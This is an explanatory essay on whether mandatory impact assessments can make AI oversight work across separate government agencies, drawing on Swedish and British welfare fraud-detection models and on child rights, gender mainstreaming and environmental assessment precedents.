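# Can mandatory impact assessments make AI oversight work across separate government agencies?

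## What cross-cutting impact assessments are, and why AI oversight is split among agencies

An impact assessment is a structured study, done before a decision, of how a proposal would affect particular people or interests and how to avoid harm. Governments sometimes use these assessments to make a department consider effects outside its own area, so that a transport ministry redrawing bus routes, for example, has to work out how the change would affect children. Several governments now ask something similar of agencies that buy or approve artificial intelligence (AI), because an AI system's effects tend to fall under several authorities at once.

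Suppose a welfare ministry buys an AI tool that scores benefit claims and flags likely fraud for investigation. The ministry's job is to pay the right amount to the right people, and the tool is meant to help with that. But the tool uses personal data, which is the data protection authority's concern. If it flags women or immigrants more often than it should, that concerns the equality body. Some claimants are parents, so delayed payments may concern the children's ombudsperson. An AI authority may have rules for the software itself. None of these four bodies signs the contract, and the ministry may never tell them about it.

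In 2013 Försäkringskassan, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency, introduced a machine learning model (software that learns patterns from past cases) to give applicants a risk score. A high score automatically started an investigation, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. The agency used the model on temporary parental benefit, which pays parents who stay at home with a sick child. Women took 63 per cent of the days of that benefit in 2025, according to Försäkringskassan's *Social Insurance in Figures 2026* (2026), so mistakes by the fraud tool were likely to raise a question of equality too.

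The agency kept using the tool despite early warnings from within government. In 2016 Sweden's Integrity Committee described the practice as "citizen profiling", according to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. In 2018 ISF, the inspectorate that supervises the agency, concluded that the algorithm did not meet the standard of equal treatment. The agency replied that the analysis was flawed. In 2020 one of the agency's data protection officers warned that its profiling of people had no legal basis, Computer Weekly reported.

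Journalists then got the data from ISF, which held the same dataset the agency had refused to release. It covered 6,129 people whom the agency had investigated in 2017. The model had picked 5,082 of them and the agency had drawn the other 1,047 at random, which gave the newsroom Lighthouse Reports a baseline. In November 2024, Lighthouse and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that the model wrongly and disproportionately flagged women, people of foreign background, low earners and people without degrees. They also reported that it was bad at finding men and rich people who had cheated. IMY, the data protection authority, opened an inquiry in June 2025, and its *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* lists the Lighthouse article as one of the reasons. The agency took the tool out of use during the inquiry, saying it wanted to check the tool against the EU's new AI law. IMY then closed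 the case because the risk had gone, without deciding whether the tool had been lawful.

A silo is an agency that decides within its own remit, with little knowledge of, or accountability for, the effects in another agency's remit. Försäkringskassan lacked accountability more than knowledge, since it had received many warnings about the tool by 2020. The bodies that warned about the tool did not stop it, and the data protection authority, which had the power to stop it, did not open a case until the press had investigated.

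As a remedy, many reformers propose a cross-cutting mandate, which requires all departments to take account of an aim that is the main business of at most one of them. Such a mandate would have required the agency to ask in 2013, before launch, how the model would affect women, immigrants and children. It is less certain that the agency would have answered candidly, given how it received ISF's answer.

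### How governments divide the oversight of AI

AI is used in work that the state already regulates, such as hiring, medicine, lending and benefit payments, and the existing regulators keep their authority when new AI rules are added. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares the official instruments of seven countries and the European Union as of 15 August 2026. In this comparison, the EU, the UK and the US divide oversight in quite different ways.

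The EU has the most unified AI law. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some practices and sets duties for "high-risk" systems, though a later regulation has revised the timetable for several of those duties. Article 27 will require certain users of high-risk AI to assess its effects on fundamental rights before using it. Even under this single law, the EU divides enforcement among the European Commission, the Commission's AI Office and institutions in each member state, and data protection authorities still apply their own law to the same systems.

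The UK has no general AI regulator. In a 2023 white paper, the government asked existing regulators to interpret five principles within their current mandates: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the chance to contest a decision. The Information Commissioner's Office does this for personal data, the Financial Conduct Authority for finance, and the Competition and Markets Authority for competition. A separate AI Security Institute studies serious security risks. Prabhakar and colleagues say that a regulator that knows its sector can fit the rules to the harms found there, but that this works only if each regulator has enough authority and money and they all interpret the principles in roughly the same way.

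The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. Federal policy consists of presidential orders, purchasing rules, the existing powers of agencies that oversee particular sectors, and voluntary standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Many of the binding rules come from the states. Presidential orders are easy to reverse. In January 2025, for example, the new administration revoked Executive Order 14110, which had directed federal agencies on AI safety and civil rights.

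A British tool similar to the Swedish one gives some idea of how divided oversight works day to day. Since May 2022 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine learning model to flag suspicious requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, from the National Audit Office (NAO), reports an estimated saving of £4.4 million. According to DWP's public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official decides each flagged case without knowing that a model referred it, and DWP mixes in a random control group. DWP withholds the model's design, its datasets and how often the department uses it from that record.

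DWP assesses the model's fairness itself. In February 2024 its internal analysis found "statistically significant" disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Outsiders learned of this through a freedom of information request. According to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*, a parliamentary committee then concluded that the department "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", and DWP promised to publish its analysis of bias. It first published detailed results in July 2025, and it concludes that there are "minimal concerns" of discrimination.

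Another watchdog, the IMA, protects the rights of EU citizens who live in the UK, so it asked only whether the model treated those people unfairly. It visited DWP, saw classified data, learned that nationality was not a risk factor in the model, and decided to take no further action (*DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). It also drew on DWP's fairness assessment, DWP's public record of the tool, and reports by the auditor and the information regulator. But the public record relies on the same fairness assessment for its conclusion, so it is not independent evidence. Leaving nationality out of a model also does not guarantee equal results by nationality, because other inputs can act as proxies for it. The IMA may well have reached the right answer, but it examined only the question within its remit and took much of the rest on trust.

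### The steps of an assessment, and who takes them

Most impact assessments follow similar stages, whatever they protect. The table follows the model in the *Common Framework of Reference on Child Rights Impact Assessment* (2020), a guide from ENOC, the European network of children's ombudspersons. ENOC counts eight stages because it treats the scrutiny of children's involvement as a separate stage.

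| Step | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | A quick check on whether the proposal needs a full study, with a record of the reasons | The officials drafting the proposal, from what they already know |
| Scoping | They set out the aims, the rights at stake, the groups affected and whom to consult | The same officials, who also choose which departments and experts to involve |
| Evidence and consultation | They gather statistics, research and the views of those affected | The same officials; experts, practitioners and affected people supply the knowledge |
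| Analysis | They rate each effect as positive, neutral or negative, group by group | The same officials, sometimes with advice from a central team |
| Mitigation | They list alternatives, amendments or compensation, with costs; dropping the proposal is one option | Officials recommend, a senior manager signs off, the decision-maker accepts or refuses |
| Publication | The department releases the study and its reasons for refusing any advice | The department |
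| Review | Someone checks whether the department acted on the advice and what the measure did in practice | The department, with an ombudsperson or other outside monitor |

As the right-hand column shows, the department that wants the proposal does nearly all the work. Outsiders take part mainly during consultation, if officials invite them, and after publication. ENOC notes that the people who write these assessments often do so only once or twice a year, so they have little chance to become good at it. It recommends a core team to advise them and a standing group of experts to comment on drafts.

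Screening deserves particular suspicion because it determines whether the remaining steps happen, and the people who do it may know little about the interest being assessed. In the welfare ministry, the fraud team would do the screening, and might sincerely conclude that a fraud model has nothing to do with children.

ENOC also wants the assessment done while officials can still realistically change the proposal. Even a timely, thorough assessment does not bind decision-makers. As Payne (2020) writes in *Child Rights Impact Assessment*, a review for ENOC, assessments exist to "inform decisions, not make them". If decision-makers reject the advice, ENOC asks at most that they explain why publicly.

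An impact assessment predicts a measure's effects before the decision, while an evaluation is a later study of its actual effects. People who work on children's rights call these a child rights impact *assessment* and a child rights impact *evaluation*. Without an evaluation, nobody checks whether the predictions were right. For the Swedish tool, an assessment would have estimated in 2013 whom the model was likely to flag. ISF and the journalists carried out an evaluation using the 2017 cases.

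### The two older mandates

A child rights impact assessment (CRIA) is an impact assessment that uses the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child as its standard. The Committee on the Rights of the Child, the body of experts that monitors the treaty, gave the idea its standing. The Convention already required governments to make the child's best interests a primary consideration in all actions concerning children. In its General Comment No. 5 of 2003, an official interpretation of the treaty, the Committee reasoned that a government cannot do this without "a continuous process of child impact assessment" to predict how any proposed law, policy or budget would affect children, followed by an evaluation of the actual effects. It wanted the process built into government at all levels and as early as possible, and it commended states that had already passed laws requiring formal impact statements.

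The Committee's argument is about departments working in isolation. "Few, if any, government departments have no effect on children's lives," it wrote, and it named finance, planning, employment and defence as well as the departments more obviously concerned with children. It considered putting all children's services into a single department but rejected the idea as impracticable. It also feared that such a department could marginalise children further, presumably because other departments would no longer feel responsible for them. Both objections largely apply to a ministry of AI too.

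Gender mainstreaming is the policy of considering equality between women and men in all policies, at all stages, by the officials who normally make them. Its main tool is the gender impact assessment. The term appeared in a European Community programme in 1991, and the policy took hold in 1995, when 189 governments adopted the *Beijing Declaration and Platform for Action* at the UN's women's conference in Beijing. They agreed to "seek to ensure" that an analysis of the impact on women and on men precedes policy decisions, and to give all ministries the mandate to review their policies from a gender perspective. They also agreed to place responsibility for this at the highest possible level and to set up a structure to coordinate ministries and monitor progress.

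The European Commission followed within months, publishing *Incorporating equal opportunities for women and men into all Community policies* on 21 February 1996. It committed to going beyond special measures for women by "mobilising all general policies and measures specifically for the purpose of achieving equality". The full definition, reproduced in Pollack and Hafner-Burton's *Mainstreaming gender in the European Union* (2000), requires officials to consider effects on women and men at the planning stage. Pollack and Hafner-Burton attribute the decision partly to timing, because Sweden, Finland and Austria had joined the Union in 1995 with experience of the policy at home. The Commission had also already tried to work environmental concerns into every field, so the idea seemed familiar. By early 1998, 29 of its services had appointed an official to promote the policy and there was a guide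 to gender impact assessment, according to the Commission's *Progress report from the Commission on the follow-up of the Communication* (1998).

These two are the closest precedents for the AI mandates because they also rely on a written study to make officials take an aim seriously when those officials have other priorities and mostly no training in it. Both also concern rights and fair treatment, which an assessor usually has to judge rather than measure. Environmental impact assessment is older, but it typically concerns a particular project, such as a road or a dam, with effects on air and water that an engineer can estimate. The comparison with AI is limited because an AI system, unlike a law, can change its behaviour when it is retrained on new data.

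### What would count as success

People who argue about these mandates often misunderstand each other because they mean different things by success. *Process* means that the department did the assessment on time and with the required steps. For the welfare tool, that would be a study finished before the ministry signs the contract. *Output* means that the policy or system changed, such as a decision to remove an input that works against immigrants. *Outcome* means that people were better off, which here would be fewer honest parents under investigation.

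The outcomes of impact assessments matter most, but governments seldom go back to measure them. Payne reviewed the published research on child rights impact assessment (CRIA) and surveyed the members of the European Network of Ombudspersons for Children (ENOC), 30 of whom replied out of 43. She found CRIA in use in a few places, including Scotland, Wales, Finland and Flanders, but no sign that anyone was systematically carrying out the evaluation that should follow an assessment. She also found little research on whether CRIA is worth doing.

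Even a government that did go back to check would struggle to say what the assessment had contributed, because ministers, the legislature, local offices and the economy also affect what happens to children. Successful assessments also tend to leave little evidence, since nobody can count harms that never happened, and a published draft doesn't show that an official quietly dropped a bad clause from an earlier one. ENOC concedes that it is often difficult to tell how far a published assessment influenced the final decision, and that influence is only an output, not an effect on children. The Swedish figures are unusual because the agency had investigated 1,047 people at random, which provided a control group that very few policies have.

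Most of the available evidence concerns process, such as whether departments completed the forms, and output, such as whether decisions changed. A changed decision is a much better sign that assessments work, since a department can complete the forms without changing anything.

The fourth question is whether an agency other than the one that wrote the assessment supplied knowledge or acted on the result. A department could do well on the first three by itself, studying its own tool honestly and improving it without ever speaking to another agency. That would be good government, but it would not show that assessments can connect separate overseers. Supplying knowledge and acting on the result are different contributions, and the Swedish case had both, seven years apart. ISF supplied the knowledge in 2018, but the tool stayed in use. IMY demanded information in June 2025, and the tool was out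 of use by mid-November.

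## The case for requiring assessments across government

Advocates of mandatory assessments across government make five claims, each of which depends on the one before. They argue that officials overlook effects outside their remit, and that a duty to assess those effects makes officials look for them. If officials look early enough, they can use what other departments know. Once they publish their assessments, parliaments, courts and voters can question them about the findings. After enough assessments, officials consider such effects out of habit.

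Much of this reasoning comes from the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1 January 1970. It requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major proposals and publish an environmental impact statement. *Environmental Assessment* (Murray, 1990), a thesis on New Zealand's version, calls this the first formal process of its kind. Children's advocates borrowed from it. *Child Impact Statements* (2026), a UNICEF USA brief for American cities, counties and states, describes child impact statements as based on existing practice on environmental and fiscal effects.

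### From overlooked effects to changed habits

In *Designs for Environmental Discourse Revisited*, the political theorist John Dryzek criticizes how governments break a complex problem into parts and give each part to a different unit. This works well if the parts have little to do with each other, but if they interact a lot, a unit can "solve" its own problem by moving it into another unit's area. One of his examples is the tall smokestack, which cleans the local air but causes acid rain far away. He argues that US pollution law makes this worse because separate statutes cover air, water and waste, and none of them accounts for pollution that moves from one to another.

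Payne cites advocates who give further reasons why children are easy to overlook: they can't vote, depend on public services more than adults do, and have poorer access to complaints procedures. An official who harms them by accident may therefore never hear about it. The Children's Rights Alliance for England (CRAE) gives an example from the lockdown of early 2021, when people in England could meet one friend outdoors for exercise. The rule worked for adults and teenagers, but a six-year-old who needs a parent along can't meet a friend one-to-one, so it in effect stopped young children from playing together.

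The argument works only if the harm was an oversight, as this one probably was. Another of CRAE's examples, the benefit cap, fits less well. The cap, introduced under a 2012 law, limited a family's total benefits to £500 a week. The Supreme Court upheld it in 2015, although three of the five judges thought it incompatible with the duty to treat children's best interests as a primary consideration. CRAE believes that a thorough assessment could have encouraged the government to soften the policy. That may be so, but ministers presumably knew that the cap would leave some families with less money. An assessment could still have given them useful information about how many children would lose out and by how much.

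A duty to write about impacts should help when officials have overlooked them. Ortolano and Shepard (1995) write that producing and circulating information on a project's impacts forces a "hard look" at them, but also report the criticism that this view of decision-making ignores politics. The duty must at least cover proposals for which officials see no reason to check for impacts. In the Dutch children's rights framework that UNICEF USA describes, officials screen laws, policies and regulations for effects on children and must justify any decision that does not put children first.

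The next claim, that assessments bring in other departments' knowledge, matters most when oversight is divided among agencies. Governments like their agencies to agree in public, so an agency that dislikes another agency's plan often has no good way to object. Murray cites research by Culhane and colleagues, who found that environmental assessment often gave agencies a way to question each other's activities and oppose each other's proposals. Other researchers she cites saw interagency review as a guard against excessive bias in the agency that wants the project.

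This requires the author to circulate a draft while the plan can still change, and the other agencies to have staff free to read it. Children's advocates ask for less. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, as quoted by Payne, wrote in 2013 that an assessment "could be based on" input from several sources, including relevant government departments. This wording permits consultation but doesn't require it, so a busy department may skip it. UNICEF USA recommends starting before key decisions are final, but it also assures governments that non-specialists can complete a statement if they have templates, data and technical support. That makes the duty easier to adopt, but it also makes it easier for a department to complete the statement without consulting others.

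Publishing assessments is supposed to put pressure on departments. Lynton Caldwell, one of NEPA's architects, thought the Act would have been "no more than a symbolic statement of good intentions" without a statement that agencies had to circulate and courts could enforce (quoted in Murray). CRAE wants members of parliament to use assessments when they scrutinise bills. This pressure depends on outsiders who read the assessment and have some power over the department. A later section covers how courts have used that power.

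UNICEF USA's most striking example of a public assessment comes from Colorado, where a partnership of businesses, charities and public bodies estimated how a 2022 ballot measure to fund an under-resourced school would affect the community. Young people and residents used the figures to inform voters. After seven failed attempts in 22 years, the measure passed with 57 per cent of the vote, and it raises $17.7 million a year. The figures may well have helped, but supporters used them to campaign for the measure, whereas a mandate is meant for departments that would rather not do an assessment.

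The last claim, about habit, draws most on Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of environmental assessment in the US Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service. In Murray's account of Taylor's argument, environmental values are "precarious" in an agency whose business is to build or develop, because they go against its natural bias. They survive there only if a group inside the agency holds them and has support from outside. Publication helps provide this support, because managers who must answer the public's comments find it harder to ignore their own analysts.

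Taylor found that the Forest Service employed 286 environmental specialists in 1966, not counting general foresters, and 1,776 in 1983. This roughly sixfold increase was not due to NEPA alone, since Congress passed several other environmental laws in the 1970s. Staff numbers also reflect process and are only weak evidence of what happened to the forests.

There is less evidence that assessments focused on children change agencies' habits. Santa Clara County in California has required a child impact statement with every paper sent to its governing board since 2011. UNICEF USA credits this with contributing to a "cultural shift" across the county's agencies, but it relies on a case study by another organisation that promotes such statements. UNICEF USA also describes the general evidence for them as "emerging". Payne notes that the UN Committee and UNICEF both hold that CRIA improves policy,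 but that many advocates rely on legal obligation and common sense because there is so little research to cite.

### How the idea reached AI

In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, published *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, a proposal for assessing the automated systems that public agencies use. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) drew directly on NEPA. They conceded that NEPA had not solved environmental problems, but credited it with making federal agencies more sensitive to environmental values and informing the public about complicated science. They hoped that assessing algorithms would have similar benefits.

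Under this scheme, an agency first publishes its own definition of an "automated decision system". It then discloses each system it has or wants, with its purpose, scope and timetable. It assesses the system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to particular communities, and plans how outside researchers will get access once the system is running. The public comments on this before the agency commits to the system. Anyone who thinks the assessment is inadequate can go to an oversight body or to court. The agency repeats the process on a regular schedule, for example every two years.

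The timing gives the agency some leverage over the vendor. Before signing, the agency can insist that the vendor waive trade secrecy over tests of accuracy and bias, and a refusal would itself be useful information. Reisman and colleagues also wanted the requirement to cover free systems. Palantir had given the New Orleans police its analytics platform at no charge, which made it less visible to the city council. After journalists revealed the arrangement, the mayor's office let the contract expire.

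Other government agencies have a small part in this scheme. Reisman and colleagues wanted each agency to become an expert on its own systems, and they looked mainly to researchers and the public for outside scrutiny. They criticised Europe's data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) because organisations don't have to publish them and no outside researcher reviews them. But an organisation whose DPIA finds a high risk it cannot reduce must consult the data protection regulator. A cross-cutting mandate for AI would need to combine scrutiny by researchers and the public with consultation of the regulator, and also involve the equality body and the children's ombudsperson.

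*An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) distinguishes two aims that earlier advocates tended to treat as one. The first is to make the people who build a system think about its effects early, while it is still easy to change. The second is to record what they decided and why, so that others can hold them to account and lawmakers can write better rules later. Selbst, a law professor, expects early reflection to improve systems only in organisations "motivated by social obligation rather than mere compliance", but the record is useful whatever the organisation's motive.

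Selbst was writing about technology firms, which worry about profit and liability, and he thinks public agencies need a separate analysis. Still, a welfare ministry under pressure to cut fraud also has reasons to do the minimum. If so, the case for a mandate depends more on what outsiders can do with the record than on the hope that officials will reflect, and an assessment the ministry keeps to itself would have little value.

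Santa Clara County suggests how older and newer assessment duties could apply to the same proposal. Its board receives child impact statements and, under a 2016 law cited by Reisman and colleagues, must also approve any new surveillance technology before it is used. On paper, then, a proposal for AI cameras should reach the board with a statement of its effects on children. UNICEF USA's brief, last updated in March 2026, does not discuss AI, but it advises governments to start by adding questions about children to reviews they already carry out. A review of new technology would be an obvious candidate.

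### Why advocates want a duty

Guidance costs less than a requirement and causes less resentment, but the officials who most need to do an assessment are the least likely to use an optional template, because they think AI has nothing to do with their work.

In 2018 the UK Department for Education worked with charities to produce an optional child rights impact assessment template for all departments, along with online training. About three years later the Children's Rights Alliance for England found that central government had done "very few" assessments, had published hardly any of them, and had not done one for the Coronavirus Act 2020. Wales, which has had a legal duty since 2011, had completed more than 260. The comparison is not quite fair, because a government that binds itself by law probably cared more about the aim to begin with, and the number of assessments doesn't show whether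 they improved decisions. But it does suggest that guidance alone produces very few assessments.

Advocates disagree about how far the duty should extend. CRAE wants CRIAs to be mandatory across government, with backing from senior officials. UNICEF USA also favours a formal mandate, but wants it to define when a statement is necessary. It suggests starting with high-priority areas or letting legislators request a statement on a particular bill. The young people who advise Europe's children's ombudspersons went further in 2020, asking for consequences for governments that skip assessments or leave them incomplete or unused.

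An obvious objection is that a law can't make officials care about the answers on a form it requires them to fill in. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* (2025) takes this objection seriously, since Congress passed NEPA partly because it thought agencies were unsympathetic to the environment. Such agencies would seem to have little reason to act on the information.

One argument for requiring assessments is that an agency has to hire people to produce them. An agency of civil engineers that must study how its dams affect fish will hire fisheries scientists, who probably value fish more than the engineers do. The scientists then work in the same building as the engineers and attend the same meetings. A welfare ministry might hire statisticians who know how to test a model for discrimination, and some of them would object when they found it.

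Agencies may also change a project to avoid the paperwork. A full environmental impact statement is slow and expensive, and most federal actions don't need one because their expected effects are small enough. The legal scholar Brad Karkkainen has pointed out that this gives agencies a reason to make the effects smaller. But agencies may also avoid useful work, Legal Planet notes, such as managing forests to reduce the risk of fire. A ministry required to assess its AI systems could respond by choosing a simpler model that it can explain, or by describing the same model as something other than AI.

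Both replies depend on the assessment being hard work. NEPA statements can run to hundreds of pages, so they need specialists, and agencies will redesign a project to avoid writing one. Some AI assessments are much lighter. Selbst contrasts the NEPA model with Canada's, a quick, mostly multiple-choice questionnaire. The fraud team could complete something like that without hiring anyone, and would gain little by avoiding it. This part of the case therefore weakens as governments make assessments more convenient. The written record is still a reason to require them, provided that the answers are specific enough for somebody to check.

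### The argument applied to the welfare tool

If the welfare ministry from the previous section has such a duty when it plans to buy its fraud model, the children's ombudsperson needs to be involved at the screening stage. The ombudsperson needs the right to see the fraud team's note and to object if the note leaves out claimants' children.

The equality body joins next, before any testing. It knows which groups have had trouble with benefit investigations, so it can tell the ministry which error rates to compare, such as how often the model flags honest women and honest men. The data protection authority joins at the same stage to ask whether the ministry has a legal basis for profiling claimants and whether it needs all the data it plans to use. The AI authority then examines the vendor's tests and documentation before the ministry signs the contract, because the vendor would have much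 less reason to hand them over afterwards.

The ministry then publishes the assessment, with its reasons for rejecting any advice. Parliament, journalists and claimants' lawyers learn that the tool exists and can ask about specific figures. The four authorities can advise the ministry before it has spent its money, and there is a public record of their advice, but the process does not necessarily give any of them the power to stop the tool.

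If Sweden had required impact assessments, the argument over Försäkringskassan's fraud model would have happened several years earlier. Under the two-year cycle that Reisman and colleagues suggest, the agency would have assessed the model in 2013 and every two years after that. By 2019 it could have used the same 2017 cases that journalists eventually analysed.

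## The case that assessments become paperwork, and the remedies critics prefer

If Försäkringskassan had been required to assess its fraud model in 2013, it might have written that the model treated everyone equally and kept using the model. Sceptics think assessments usually turn out this way. They make five arguments, each describing a different way assessments fail, so a reform that addresses one failure may do nothing about the rest.

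### Departments judge their own proposals

An official who reports a serious harm delays the project, annoys the minister and gives opponents a document to quote. Officials can avoid these problems by reporting no harm, and they don't have to be dishonest to do so, because people who have spent a year on a plan tend to believe in it.

Governments can miss harms when the rules let them skip assessments. To prepare for leaving the EU, the British government laid 622 pieces of secondary legislation (rules made under an existing act) before Parliament. According to Sinclair, writing for the Legal Action Group, the overwhelming majority carried a one-line statement that they needed no assessment because they had no significant impact on business, charities or voluntary bodies. Many of these statements were presumably true, since much of the legislation was technical, but the test ignored effects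 on anyone else, such as children. Measures that expire within 12 months are also exempt, and during the pandemic the government extended many of them beyond 12 months without producing assessments.

Departments also choose safe subjects. Irish departments had to check policies for their effect on poverty, and they mostly checked policies designed to reduce it, according to the Scottish Government's literature review *Impact assessment in governments*. The review also describes a study of 31 regulatory impact assessments from the EU and the UK, some of which served several purposes and are counted more than once. In 16, officials had weakened the assessment or not completed it. In 13, they had used it to control other officials or manage a conflict. But in a different set of 13, the assessment had improved officials' understanding of how the policy would work.

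Advocates can fairly point to that last figure. They also reply that bad assessments are a reason to do better ones. The Scottish review agrees, and adds that academics find it easier to criticise assessments than to praise them. Outside reviewers can spot bad assessments. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which checks British departments' assessments, reported in *Government impact assessments increasingly poor quality and too late* (2023) that it had rated those for eight measures "not fit for purpose" since 2021, after none between 2016 and 2020. But if a department skips the assessment at the screening stage, outside reviewers have nothing to check.

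### Symbolic compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman asked why so much workplace inequality had survived fifty years of American civil rights law. Part of her answer was symbolic compliance, in which an organisation adopts visible procedures that signal respect for a law while its conduct stays much the same. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) sets out her account in six stages.

1. Legislators pass a vague law, or one that can be satisfied by following a procedure. US law bans discrimination at work without defining it.
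2. Lawyers and personnel managers decide what the law requires of their employer. They mostly treat it as a risk of lawsuits.
3. They create policies, complaints procedures and diversity officers, and other firms copy them.
4. Complaints go through these internal channels, so the firm's own staff settle in practice what the law means.
5. The firm uses the procedures to resist employees who try to enforce their rights.
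6. Judges start to mention the procedures, then treat them as relevant evidence, and eventually accept their mere existence as a sign that the firm did not discriminate.

Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, studied the effects of that last stage in a representative sample of federal rulings from the 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. When judges inferred fairness from a firm's procedures without asking whether the procedures worked, employers were much more likely to win. The pattern was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tend to favour employees. Some judges may already have thought the claim weak and cited the procedures as an extra reason, so the effect could be smaller than it looks.

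A mandate for AI could easily go the same way. A law might require the welfare ministry to consider "fairness". The ministry's lawyers would decide what that means, its data team would fill in a template, and a court or watchdog would later accept the template as evidence of care. The IMA's partial reliance on DWP's own fairness assessment was a mild case of this. Waldman, who interviewed engineers and privacy professionals, thinks the process is well under way in privacy law. Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) reports that he counts impact assessments among the "window dressing".

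The best reply comes from the same line of research, in which Krieger and colleagues cite evidence that some procedures work. More women and minorities became managers when American firms agreed with a federal office on goals and timetables for hiring or promoting them and had to answer for the results. Diversity training and networking programmes did little. Advocates would therefore write the duty precisely, requiring the ministry to publish how often its model wrongly flags women and how often it wrongly flags men. That requirement is harder to satisfy with a paragraph about the ministry's commitment to fairness. This evidence is about employers who fear lawsuits, and a ministry may fear bad publicity more, but either can be tempted by a procedure that looks good and changes nothing.

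### Mainstreaming overload

Governments rarely give officials more time when they add a duty to assess something, so each new duty leaves less time for the others. *Gender mainstreaming in the European Commission* (Mergaert and Minto, 2021) counts six aims that the EU's treaties now require the European Commission to consider in all its work: gender equality, social protection, non-discrimination, the environment, consumer protection and fundamental rights.

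Even with enough time, officials might give each aim less weight as the number of aims grows. The Scottish Government review calls this the "detail paradox" and cites Swedish transport planning, which has so many goals and subgoals that each has less influence on the plan. Departments in New Zealand and Quebec resisted health impact assessments, and one researcher suggests they feared similar demands from other policy areas.

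Overloaded agencies do some tasks properly and neglect others. *Bureaucratic overload and organizational policy triage* (Zink 2024) attributes differences in this triage to whether central policymakers can shift the blame for failure, whether the agency can get outside resources, and how committed its staff are to making up the shortfall. The study concerns agencies' work in general, but applied to assessments it suggests that a form's section on children will be neglected if the minister who added it takes no blame for a bad answer and the agency's staff don't much care about it.

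A harsher version of the argument is that side aims damage the main one. Mace Magazine's *Everythingism*, an opinion piece, complains that British officials hurt their work for peace in Syria by also pursuing jobs in Scotland and lower carbon emissions. It concedes that policies affect each other, and mainly objects that unelected people so often choose between the aims.

Advocates reply that the work overlaps. If the welfare ministry measures how often its model wrongly flags different groups of claimants, it can use the same figures in its data protection, equality and children's rights assessments. Many therefore propose a combined assessment, though the weaker aims may be neglected in it, a risk that a later section examines. The overlap is probably greater for one AI tool than for a whole transport plan, so this objection seems weaker for AI than for policy in general. It still applies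 if four authorities each insist on their own form.

### Specialists become expendable

A government that makes everyone responsible for equality may ask why it still pays for an equality unit. Stratigaki (2005) makes this substitution argument in *Gender mainstreaming vs positive action*, drawing on her own work on gender policy in the European Commission. She argues that opponents of equality used gender mainstreaming as an "alibi" for cutting positive action (measures specifically for women, such as earmarked funds). By her account, they did so because positive action was working. Women's share of the European Parliament had risen from 19 to 27 per cent, helped by a Europe-wide campaign and the entry of Sweden and Finland, and the number of women commissioners had risen from one to five.

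The director in charge of the Commission's 1996 mainstreaming policy had two men with no experience of gender equality draft it, and rejected the Equal Opportunities Unit's contributions as a "women's ghetto" approach. Two months after the policy came out, the unit lost its leader. The Commission handed management of its equality programme to a consortium of companies with no expertise in gender, and ended seven of the programme's nine expert groups. It also ended a protected budget for equality in education, on the grounds that its new education programme had mainstreamed the subject.

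Stratigaki took part in this conflict, and she infers some of the motives. The dates also complicate her case, because the Commission's annual employment report had dropped its chapter on women, and a later check of all its chapters for gender, by 1995, before the formal mainstreaming policy existed. Mainstreaming looks more like a convenient excuse for such cuts than their cause, though an excuse can matter a lot when a unit is fighting for its budget. Halpern, Jacquot and Le Galès (2012), in *Mainstreaming*, examined three policy sectors and also concluded that mainstreaming marginalised the policy area it was meant to promote.

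Advocates answer with a "dual strategy" that keeps the specialists and adds the general duty. The Commission accepted this in 1998, in a report the equality unit helped to write. Stratigaki also describes three women commissioners who used the mainstreaming policy to justify new work, including programmes on women in science and on violence against women. Leaders could therefore use the same policy to cut equality work or expand it, depending on whether they supported it. For AI, the obvious precaution is for the law that creates the assessment duty to protect the budgets of the equality body and the data protection authority, especially since every new assessment gives them more to read.

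### Delay and cost

Assessments take staff time and can delay useful projects. Much of this effort achieves nothing if the results arrive late or go unused. According to the Scottish Government review, a European review of 54 health impact assessments of policies found that only half reached the decision-makers. The Scottish review also cites research suggesting that governments confuse their officials by promising large benefits from assessment while expecting no extra cost and no real change in practice.

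How much delay matters depends on the tool. Waiting a few months for DWP's model for benefit advances would have postponed some savings, which the department could probably have afforded. Delaying a tool that finds cancers earlier is harder to justify, because some patients would be diagnosed later. Advocates of assessments reply that a quick screening can spare low-risk tools a full study, and that withdrawing a bad tool after ten years is expensive too. Both points are right, though quick screening also makes it easier for agencies to avoid a full assessment.

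Assessments can be both empty and expensive. The worst result would be for a department to spend months on a long document that no one with any power reads.

### What critics would do instead

One alternative is a single AI regulator that oversees the tools of every ministry. It could notice when two ministries had bought the same faulty model, and it could be given the power to order changes, whereas a ministry can reject the advice in an assessment. But the regulator would know less about benefits than the welfare ministry and less about children than the ombudsperson, and it could become isolated from other agencies. It would also have to coordinate with the bodies that enforce data protection and equality law, which would still apply to the same tools. Having the power to order changes wouldn't guarantee that the regulator used it, as IMY's late start on the Swedish tool showed.

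A strong unit at the centre of government could settle disputes between ministries. If the equality body objects to the fraud model and the welfare ministry insists on it, a unit with the head of government's backing can decide. Mergaert and Minto want the European Commission to put a senior official in charge of gender mainstreaming, with a team that can hold other departments to account. At present, they write, it is "everybody's – and nobody's – responsibility". But such a unit depends on political favour. Under Jean-Claude Juncker, the Commission's president from 2014 to 2019, the gender equality strategy was reduced to a staff working document, and his successor restored it. If the head of government wants the savings from the fraud model, the unit may not be much of a check. It may also be too small for the job. The Wales Centre for Public Policy's *The Welsh Government’s use of policy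 tools for mainstreaming equalities* reports a sense that the Welsh equality team may be overstretched and unclear about its role.

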